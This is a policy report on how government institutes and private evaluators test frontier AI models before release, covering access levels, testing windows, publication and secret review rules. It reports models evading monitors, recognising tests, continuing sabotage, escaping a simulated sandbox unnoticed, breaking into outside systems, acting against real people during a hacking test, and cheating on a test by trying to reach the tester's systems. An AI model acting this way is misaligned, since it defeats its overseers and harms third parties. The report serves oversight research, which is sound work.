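Further training, or fine-tuning, lets testers check for abilities that a model has but doesn't show. A tester prepares examples of difficult requests with good answers, the developer's computers adjust the weights to fit them, and the tester runs the original tests again. If a model that failed the tests passes after a little training, it probably had much of the ability already. The developer can run the training on its own servers without handing over the weights. But fine-tuning may produce a more dangerous model, and the examples and methods could help criminals if they leaked. OpenAI offered outsiders some fine-tuning as early as 2023, as Charnock and colleagues note, but neither it nor Anthropic listed fine-tuning in the access it gave the institutes in 2025.

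Developers can also give testers the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word, which helps testers find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, although a product with millions of users could produce it often. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers that the tester can write down in advance. Sharing the probabilities also carries a risk for the developer, because someone could use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

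With full access to the weights, a tester can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while handling a request. These may show traces of deception that don't appear in the written answer. The tester can also calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change to a prompt would affect the output. An attacker can use gradients to calculate which changes are most likely to defeat a safeguard, instead of relying on trial and error. Testers have used such methods on open-weight models, but Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried them on a closed model.

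### The argument over black-box testing

In security work, a black-box tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs, a white-box tester can examine everything inside it, and grey-box access falls anywhere in between. Testing a version of a model with its safeguards off, or reading its written reasoning, still counts as black-box access in the scheme Charnock and colleagues use, because the tester doesn't see the model's internal numbers.

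*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case against relying on black-box tests. It argued that a model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which matter and may miss jailbreaks and backdoors. The results also depend heavily on how testers phrase their questions. If a developer knows the questions, it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. And when a system combines a model with filters, an outsider can't test the parts separately.

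Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, data and the results of internal tests. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The same black-box test works on models of different designs, carries less risk for the developer and measures what the system does. Measuring behaviour is an advantage because an unusual pattern in a model's activations may never lead to harm, but this advantage depends on the model behaving in the test as it does in use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues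 that evaluators need white-box access because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them.

The two positions are compatible, because a minimum may not be enough for a dangerous model. The objection about testing the parts separately has weakened somewhat since 2024, because AISI could get individual OpenAI protections switched off and Anthropic's testers could read classifier scores. The objection about rare failures still applies, since neither arrangement gave the institutes a way to search a model's internals.

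Later proposals mostly address how to provide deeper access safely. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) set out safeguards for remote evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that testers, like developers, have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train its next model on them, and a government's questions about weapons may be too sensitive to share.

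Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels to make clear what developers and testers mean by access. The lowest combines black-box access, including versions with safeguards off and written reasoning, with basic information. The middle level adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the responses of filters and fuller information on the developer's own tests. The highest adds access to the model's internals and the developer's full test reports. They argue that developers could provide the middle level now without serious security risks. By the companies' accounts, the institutes had only part of the lowest level of model access in 2025, since neither account mentions the tested models' written reasoning. But the institutes also had filter responses, which belong to the middle level.

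### Why developers hold back

Developers limit access mainly to prevent theft of the weights, protect trade secrets and save staff time. Theft is the most serious risk, because a developer could not take back a stolen model. Testing organisations are also targets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to reach public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

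Fear of theft is a good reason not to send the weights to a tester, but a poor reason to refuse fine-tuning or an examination of the activations, because the developer can run both on its own servers. Casper and colleagues described an arrangement in which an auditor can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it. Apollo Research takes the fear of theft seriously but notes that other industries, such as cybersecurity, have solved similar problems.

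Trade secrets are harder to protect, since testers can't forget what they have learned. An evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally pass on one company's methods to another. If the tester is a government body, there is also the question of who else in government will see the material. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a recent request for officials at the American center to report informally to a White House office.

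Deep access takes a lot of staff time. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI, and Anthropic kept daily contact with the government testers during critical phases. The engineers who understand a safeguard well enough to help a tester are often the ones the company needs to finish it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each developer appoint one person to coordinate the work and follow a common standard, so that the parties don't have to renegotiate everything for each model.

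Developers are cautious about sharing documents for the same reasons. Testers can learn things from documents that they can't learn from the model. A tester who knows which dangerous subjects were in the training data can write better questions. Records of internal use may show who can run an unreleased model and whether anyone watches what it does. But a competitor could also learn from such documents how the company builds its models, and an attacker could learn where its defences are weak. The institutes received documents on safeguards in 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention giving them training data or the companies' own security plans.

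### METR's access at Anthropic

When a tester's staff work inside the company, they can look for evidence that the company didn't think to send them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for some of the worst risks, since a company may use a model internally long before it goes on sale. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, so they can also examine how a company monitors its models and responds to warning signs.

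Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind with METR on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

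METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

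METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which nobody could learn by questioning a finished model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The assessment was based largely on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish.

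The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

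The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. A tester with only the public report would have had much less reason to question Anthropic's answer.

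METR's other work for Anthropic shows how much access can vary within a single relationship. To review Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR had internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August 2026 report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight.

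Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Unlike those examiners, METR has no legal powers and is there by invitation. Neither AISI nor CAISI has announced a similar arrangement with a developer, although both have access to government secrets about weapons and cyberattacks that METR is unlikely to see. Anthropic has said that by 15 December it will propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

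## How much time do the testers get?

In the few cases where developers have published figures, AISI and CAISI have had between three working days and eight days to test a new model before its release. Private evaluators have sometimes had three weeks. Most test windows are undisclosed, and nearly all the published figures for the two institutes come from Anthropic, so they may not be typical.

### From training to general release

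A model goes through roughly five stages on its way to the public, and they often overlap:

1. **Training.** The developer's own staff test some checkpoints along the way.
2. **Internal use.** Employees start using an early version for their own work, such as writing code.
3. **Outside testing.** Government institutes and private evaluators receive a version, often while the developer is still changing the model.
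4. **Limited release.** Selected customers or partners use the model.
5. **General release.** Anyone can buy access.

AISI and CAISI have mostly tested models during the outside testing stage, in the last days or weeks before general release. They have sometimes tested later, as when CAISI attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent. Executive Order 14409 puts the government's review just before limited release. The announced agreements don't mention testing before internal use.

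A company can use a model internally for weeks before an outsider sees it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. The card includes work by outside testers, so they had access to the model at some point before then.

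Anthropic ran its own 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before using it more widely inside the company as an agent that works through long tasks with little supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, while employees were using the model under monitoring. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved. An outside tester given only the final version would have tested a better-behaved model than the one employees had been using.

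Apollo Research's case for testing models before the final checkpoint gained support in July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Earlier outside testing would help with this kind of risk, but it could not replace monitoring of internal use, which is how Anthropic found the worst behaviour in Mythos Preview.

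### Documented test windows

The table lists test windows from 2024 to late 2026. Most come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who had an AI model research the public record and then spot-checked and corrected the results. Its figures for AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 match Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) and *System Card* (2026), respectively. SecureBio is a private group that tests models for biological risks.

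| What the testers examined | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
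| Safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Mid-2025 | AISI | May to August, with roughly weekly meetings |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least two or three days of attacks on the model |
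| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's own research | Not a release | METR | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |

Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most types of serious risk and most test methods. None of the AISI or CAISI tests of a single model in the table comes close. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, or about 20 working days, but METR's evaluation took three weeks.

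The two long entries, AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards and METR's stay at Anthropic, were ongoing projects not tied to a single launch date. An institute that works with a company between launches can get far more time than one that waits for each new model.

The evidence for the rest of 2026 is less exact. Some testers told Axios in July that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. In September a British government spokesperson said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "last week", before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The statement doesn't give the length of the test.

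### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

The order allows up to 30 days for review before a company releases a model to trusted partners, and the public gets the model after the partners do. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release can therefore be delayed by more than 30 days. If a company used the full 30 days and then gave its partners four weeks, the public would get the model about two months after the review began.

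The order also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, though a developer might avoid extra delay by making its request early.

Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft set the window at 90 days, but Trump abandoned it in May. The final order does not require companies to delay a model's release until evaluators finish, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that officials completed the detailed framework by its August deadline. Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders don't know how many days companies give in practice.

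The Federation of American Scientists accepts that adding the independent assessors it proposes would lengthen the process, but considers the delay manageable because the research centres it has in mind already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

### Why testing takes time

Tests of agents are slow because the tasks are long. Suppose an institute has 100 tasks that each take a model six hours, and runs each one five times, for a total of 3,000 hours. If the developer lets the institute run 100 attempts at once, the work takes 30 hours. If it allows only ten at once, the work takes twelve and a half days. Usage limits can therefore matter more than the number of days of access. Axios found that researchers often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its cap.

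Some tests need many more repeats than that. For one benchmark of computer tasks, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 89 tasks 15 times each, or 1,335 runs. Someone then has to check how the model got its answers. Anthropic corrected one of Opus 4.6's scores twelve days after releasing the model and others after a month, because better checks had found more cases of cheating or unintended solutions. The corrections were small, but a tester with three working days would have had to report the original scores.

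Studies with human participants take even longer. To find out whether Opus 4.6 could help scientists with new kinds of biology, Anthropic split 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology into two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed plans. The writing alone took as long as AISI's entire test of the same model, and several experts then had to grade the plans.

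Differences in the time allowed can also make comparisons between models less reliable. In another trial, experts tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical errors. The groups using Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 errors, those using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. The newest model, Opus 4.6, came second, but the groups with more time made fewer errors. Anthropic acknowledged that the time allowed may explain some of the difference.

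New abilities often need new tests, which testers may not be able to build in the time they have. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release, and a second on 26 January. It found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

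Testers keep needing new tests because models improve so quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Harder tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a tougher version of one hacking benchmark would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

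A short window can produce useful results if the tests already exist. In its three working days with Opus 4.6, AISI checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, found no instances, and compared its behaviour with that of two earlier models. It could do this quickly because it had run similar tests on Opus 4.5 a few months before. AISI also listed what it had not covered, including every other way a misbehaving model might cause harm. Short windows therefore favour tests like those already run, which is a weakness when the main worry is a new ability.

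Developers are short of time too. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, partly because of time pressure. The company did not think this posed a significant risk in this case, but warned that a model with bad goals could influence its own evaluation this way. A government team with a few days and a similar amount of work might be tempted to do the same.

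### What a 30-day review of every model would require

Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, about one every 12 days. If the US government reviewed each for 30 days, it would have two or three Google models under review at any time. If five developers released models at that pace, it would have about twelve reviews running at once.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the order covers only models above a secret threshold for hacking ability, other developers may release less often, and a review of a slightly changed model could reuse much of the earlier work. But it shows that long windows burden governments as well as companies. If AISI divided 100 technical staff among twelve reviews, each would get about eight people, with nobody left to build new tests. With one-week reviews, the same five developers would need only about three reviews at a time.

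Longer testing windows would require either many more testers or a way to choose which models get a full review. Choosing seems more realistic, but it's hard to do well because testers may not know that a model has a dangerous new ability until they've tested it.

### When the findings come too late

Neither AISI nor CAISI can veto a release. If an institute runs out of time, it can only ask for more, and the developer can refuse and launch on schedule. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. He saw short testing windows as one result.

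Even a test that finishes before launch can leave little time to act on the results. According to Anthropic, AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025 and spent eight days on it. Anthropic released the model on Monday 24 November. It had about four days to respond, including a weekend, if the eight days were calendar days, but if they were working days, testing ended on the day of the launch.

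A late finding still has some value when the model is closed, because the developer can tighten its filters, retrain the model or withdraw it. But nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A veto would therefore be more useful for open-weight models, although it would also do more damage if the testers were wrong.

### The case for short windows

Developers have good reasons to keep testing windows short. Testing takes staff time, and a competitor may release two models during a month's delay. Under a voluntary system, the companies that cooperate most are also the most disadvantaged, which could discourage them from cooperating at all. Delay can also reduce safety because customers keep using an older model that may have weaker safeguards, and security teams wait longer for a tool that could help them find flaws before attackers do.

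These arguments are strongest for minor updates. After Opus 4.6 came out, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that even Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days, which "is not enough time". thezvi would probably have been fine with releasing the model after proper testing.

Some of the conflict with launch dates is also avoidable. If employees use a model for six weeks before launch, outsiders could test it during the same six weeks without delaying the launch. The model may change in the meantime, so testers would have to check whether their results still held for the released version. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.5. It ran its slow biology trials on an earlier checkpoint, then compared scores on automated tests to confirm that the released model was about equally capable. Giving outsiders earlier access to valuable unreleased models would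 increase the risk of leaks, but that risk seems acceptable for the most capable ones.

There is better evidence that government tests have changed safeguards than that they have changed launch dates. The institutes' work in 2025 led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair specific flaws, some in products already on sale. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, Reuters reported. Reuters attributed the delay to growing official concern about powerful models, not to a particular test result.

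Two weeks earlier, the US government had acted only after a release. It issued a directive three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, partly because of a disagreement over a jailbreak, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI. The executive order was then ten days old, and officials were still designing its 30-day review.

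## Who decides what is published?

Developers and governments together decide which test results to make public, mostly under terms they keep private. AISI publishes some findings about named models and withholds others. CAISI has published little since June 2026, when Trump administration officials told it to pause its public reports.

Suppose a tester discovers that an unreleased model gives useful help with a cyberattack. The finding can take any of five routes, and often takes more than one:

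- The institute can publish a report under its own name. It chooses the wording, although the developer may have a right to see the text first.
- The developer can describe the finding in its system card, which customers and journalists read on the day of release. The developer then decides how much to include.
- The institute can fold the result into an aggregate report on trends, without company names.
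- The institute can tell only the developer, so that the developer can fix the problem.
- The government can put the finding in a classified file, which few of the developer's own engineers may be allowed to read.

In 2025, AISI reported vulnerabilities privately to OpenAI. The public learned of the reports that September, when OpenAI described them, and has seen only the company's summary.

In February 2024, AISI set out a general policy of publishing a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information, and keeping the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model for the tests. AISI makes the selection, but the exception for proprietary information also gives developers a strong say, because they know best which facts are trade secrets. How AISI and developers settle disputes over particular passages isn't public.

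### The joint reports of 2024

In late 2024 the British and American institutes published two unusually full reports on named models. The first covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model. The second covered OpenAI's o1 and came out on 18 December, 13 days after the model's full release.

Both reports explained the tests, gave scores for biology, hacking and software development, and compared those scores with those of rival companies' models. The Sonnet report also covered safeguards, which the testers often got around with publicly known jailbreaks. The institutes warned that they worked with limited time and resources.

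These reports let readers check a developer's account of its model against a government document that included the method. The timing was less helpful, because customers had been using both models for weeks before they could read the governments' findings. The developers had heard the findings earlier.

The format did not become routine. In 2025 the institutes left it to OpenAI and Anthropic to describe their joint testing.

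### What the public gets for 2026 models

AISI still publishes reports on named models. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a significant improvement on multi-step cyberattack simulations.

AISI's findings about Claude Opus 4.6 came out in two stages. Anthropic's system card, published in February, included AISI's finding of no sabotage. In a later post, AISI gave results from a different test, in which a model takes over a task after sabotage has already begun. Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage 3% of the time, Mythos Preview 7% and the newer Opus 4.7 never. These results don't contradict the earlier finding, but someone who had read only the system card would have had a more reassuring picture of Opus 4.6.

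Developers sometimes acknowledge the same problems that government tests reveal. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests to study how easily a monitor can catch a misbehaving model. It concluded that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each acknowledged the same problem in their own latest models.

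The table compares what developers and AISI each published about five models.

| Model | From the developer | From AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | System card with AISI's finding of no sabotage, and the gaps in its tests | Continued existing sabotage 3% of the time |
| Claude Mythos Preview | System card that includes outside testers' work | A separate report on hacking; continued existing sabotage 7% of the time |
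| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning had become significantly harder to monitor | Without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Harder to monitor than earlier versions | Wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it |
| "DERWENT" | Unknown, because AISI did not name the developer | Escaped a simulated sandbox unnoticed in 32% of the attempts it carried out |

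AISI's results can also arrive late. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra by September, but its monitoring results for the model came out in December, though some of that testing may have taken place after the release. Customers usually get a system card on the day a model is released, while an institute's report may come only after they have chosen a model and built products on it.

### The model called DERWENT

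In its December results, AISI called the newest model DERWENT and did not disclose its actual name or developer. The DERWENT result is important. In the same test, earlier models had escaped unnoticed in fewer than 15% of the attempts they carried out, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which AISI did name, had done so in 45%.

The most likely explanation is that DERWENT was unreleased and its developer allowed publication only under a code name. But AISI may have chosen the code name itself, and it has used code names for publicly available models. In May 2024, it published results for five such models, identifying them only by colours.

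Publishing DERWENT's result under a code name is better than not publishing it, because the result adds to the evidence that the problem isn't confined to one company. But nobody can use it to check a company's claims. Readers can't compare it with the developer's system card, ask the developer what it has changed, or find out whether customers now have the same version. They will probably also guess who the developer is, which is unfair to any company they wrongly suspect.

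Aggregate reports also lack information about individual models. The UK AI Security Institute described its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as its first public analysis of trends in the systems it had tested since November 2023. A minister can use these trends to decide how much to spend on cyber defence, but a hospital choosing between two companies' models learns nothing about either one from them.

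### CAISI's unpublished evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the government has not said how many it has published. Outsiders can probably find no more than ten published reports on specific models. If that rough count is right, at least three quarters of the evaluations are unpublished.

Most of the reports CAISI has published since 2025 concern Chinese models. It assessed several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and later compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other companies' models. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the comparison combined nine widely used public benchmarks with PortBench, an internal test of how well models move software tools from one programming language to another. The item also reported that TRAINS, a government task force that tests models for national security risks,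 had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use.

This pattern has innocent explanations. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI probably learns no trade secrets by testing them, and assessing adversaries' systems is part of CAISI's mission. But CAISI also has no relationship with DeepSeek to protect. As a result, the US government has published detailed examinations of Chinese models but little about American ones.

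In June 2026 the White House restricted CAISI further. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

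The pause lasted well beyond the order's August deadline for the framework. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By late that month NIST had still published a document from the center on testing methods, but a document of that kind doesn't show how a particular model performed.

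There is no sign that the companies asked for the pause. A week before it became public, OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened. So even if a developer agrees to let CAISI publish everything, the public may see none of it, because CAISI's superiors can overrule both CAISI and the developer. Developers can still describe CAISI's findings in their system cards, which are now almost the only source of those findings for unreleased American models.

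### The framework nobody outside can read

The government is also keeping its testing rules secret. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the executive order. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. American allies outside the process, presumably including Britain, would have to guess what the framework contained.

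The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and does not appear to have been published since. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. The group sued on 1 September, and Allen (2026) explained why in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group agreed that the government should test frontier models rigorously, but objected that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress or the public.

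Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote in mid-September that the government had released 132 pages of records, but that these revealed the framework only "very partly". Later that month, the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused that too on 30 October, despite the agreement.

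The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which is the best public evidence about the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI developers naming the "trusted partners" that the government has cleared to use a model before its release.

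These messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving developers' customers more than a month before they had finished the rules. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The message and the restriction may be connected, but the index doesn't identify the companies or models.

The government gave three reasons for withholding the framework: national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal deliberations. The third looks open to challenge because officials have shown the document to participating companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these reasons by early November.

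Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its exact threshold for hacking ability, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and foreign governments would learn what American testers can measure. The government says it can't release any part of the seven pages, but it could withhold the threshold and still publish who takes part, how long a review lasts and how a company can contest a decision.

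Because the rules are secret, test results would be hard to interpret even if the government published them. Readers would learn little from hearing that a model fell below a threshold they didn't know. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the government would keep its criteria and reasoning from the public. Secrecy may also affect competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave companies, and that groups on the left and right wanted the text published. Fortune quoted warnings that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

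### Would an institute criticise a company it needs?

Developers benefit from government testing. Specialists with access to secret information look for faults in their products at public expense. A developer can also mention in its system card that a government institute tested the model, which makes the model sound safer whether or not the institute found serious faults. Every successful voluntary test also gives developers an argument against compulsory testing.

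An institute has more to lose, because a developer embarrassed by its report can send the next model late, switch off fewer safeguards or send nothing. A former METR researcher said that testers have to stay on companies' "good side", and this applies to governments too. Withholding models is about the worst thing a developer can do to an institute whose purpose is to test the newest ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that AISI would not get to test new models from either company.

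There is fairly strong evidence that AISI doesn't only publish results that favour the developers who give it access. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI published its *Incident Report* a week later. The episode was embarrassing for AISI, which had given the agents open internet access with some safety filters disabled, and for Anthropic, because AISI named Claude Mythos 5 as one of the models involved. The sabotage and sandbox results were also unfavourable to Anthropic's models.

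But AISI names companies selectively. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* noted that AISI did not name the other five models in the July incident. AISI has also described a model that cheated so persistently on a faulty, unsolvable test that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI called this a "particularly stark example" but identified the model only as "the model tested".

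Anthropic's models appear in most of AISI's critical findings about named models. This is weak evidence that they are worse than others, because Anthropic may allow AISI to publish more or may have given it more models to test. If so, the system puts more open companies at a disadvantage, since a company that insists on code names has fewer bad results linked to its products.

The timing alone is weak evidence that Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from AISI in September was connected to the July incident, especially as the US government was by then helping to decide who could see new models.

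The published findings show that AISI is willing to criticise developers, but not how often it has held back criticism. If an institute dropped a damaging result or softened its wording after a call from the company, nobody outside would know. A yearly count of completed tests would help without revealing secrets about any model, particularly if it included how many results the institute had withheld and how often developers had asked it to.

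### The case for keeping findings private

Publishing a weakness before the developer has fixed it helps attackers. Security researchers usually give a software company time to repair a flaw, often 90 days, before they describe it in public. Such a delay works well for a jailbreak that a new filter can block, but less well for a method that defeats several companies' safeguards, because the first company to fix the problem may be months ahead of the last.

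Some details are dangerous to publish even after the flaw is fixed. To prove that a model can help someone make a pathogen, a tester would have to publish some of that help. Publishing only a score is safer, but criminals could still use it to choose which model to try. Test questions also lose their value once they are public.

Confidentiality also makes developers more candid. In 2025 Anthropic handed over a list of a filter's known weaknesses, which an engineer is unlikely to do if the list may appear in a government report. Since access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the publication terms can offer less of it. A rule that institutes must publish everything could lead to more reports but less thorough tests.

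These are good reasons to withhold attack methods and hazardous answers, and to delay reporting faults that a developer can fix, but not to hide which version of a model an institute tested, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, or whether the institute agrees with the developer's summary. AISI's list of gaps in the Opus 4.6 system card gave readers some of this information without helping an attacker. METR went further in its October assessment of Anthropic, publishing a conclusion and a range of uncertainty, although much of the evidence stayed private.

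## Have developers kept their promises of early access?

By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were regularly giving AISI or CAISI new models before release. Google's record was mixed. For Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the main Chinese developers, public documents rarely show that either institute received a model before release. Few of these companies clearly broke a promise of access, because what they signed required little, but most did less than ministers had led the public to expect.

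### The record in 2024

Politico reported in April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI any of their models before release. London-based Google DeepMind was the only one of the four that had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then one of the most powerful models on the market, without giving AISI any time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

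The Bletchley statement did not require early access, so the companies had not broken it. But Anthropic and OpenAI had apparently not delivered what Sunak announced in June 2023, which Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* described as early access to new models.

Clark had a point about the difficulty. AISI was only a few months old, and early access requires a secure connection, confidentiality terms and an agreed plan of tests. But Anthropic and OpenAI overcame these obstacles with a few months of work, and by the end of the year both institutes had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.

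### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro
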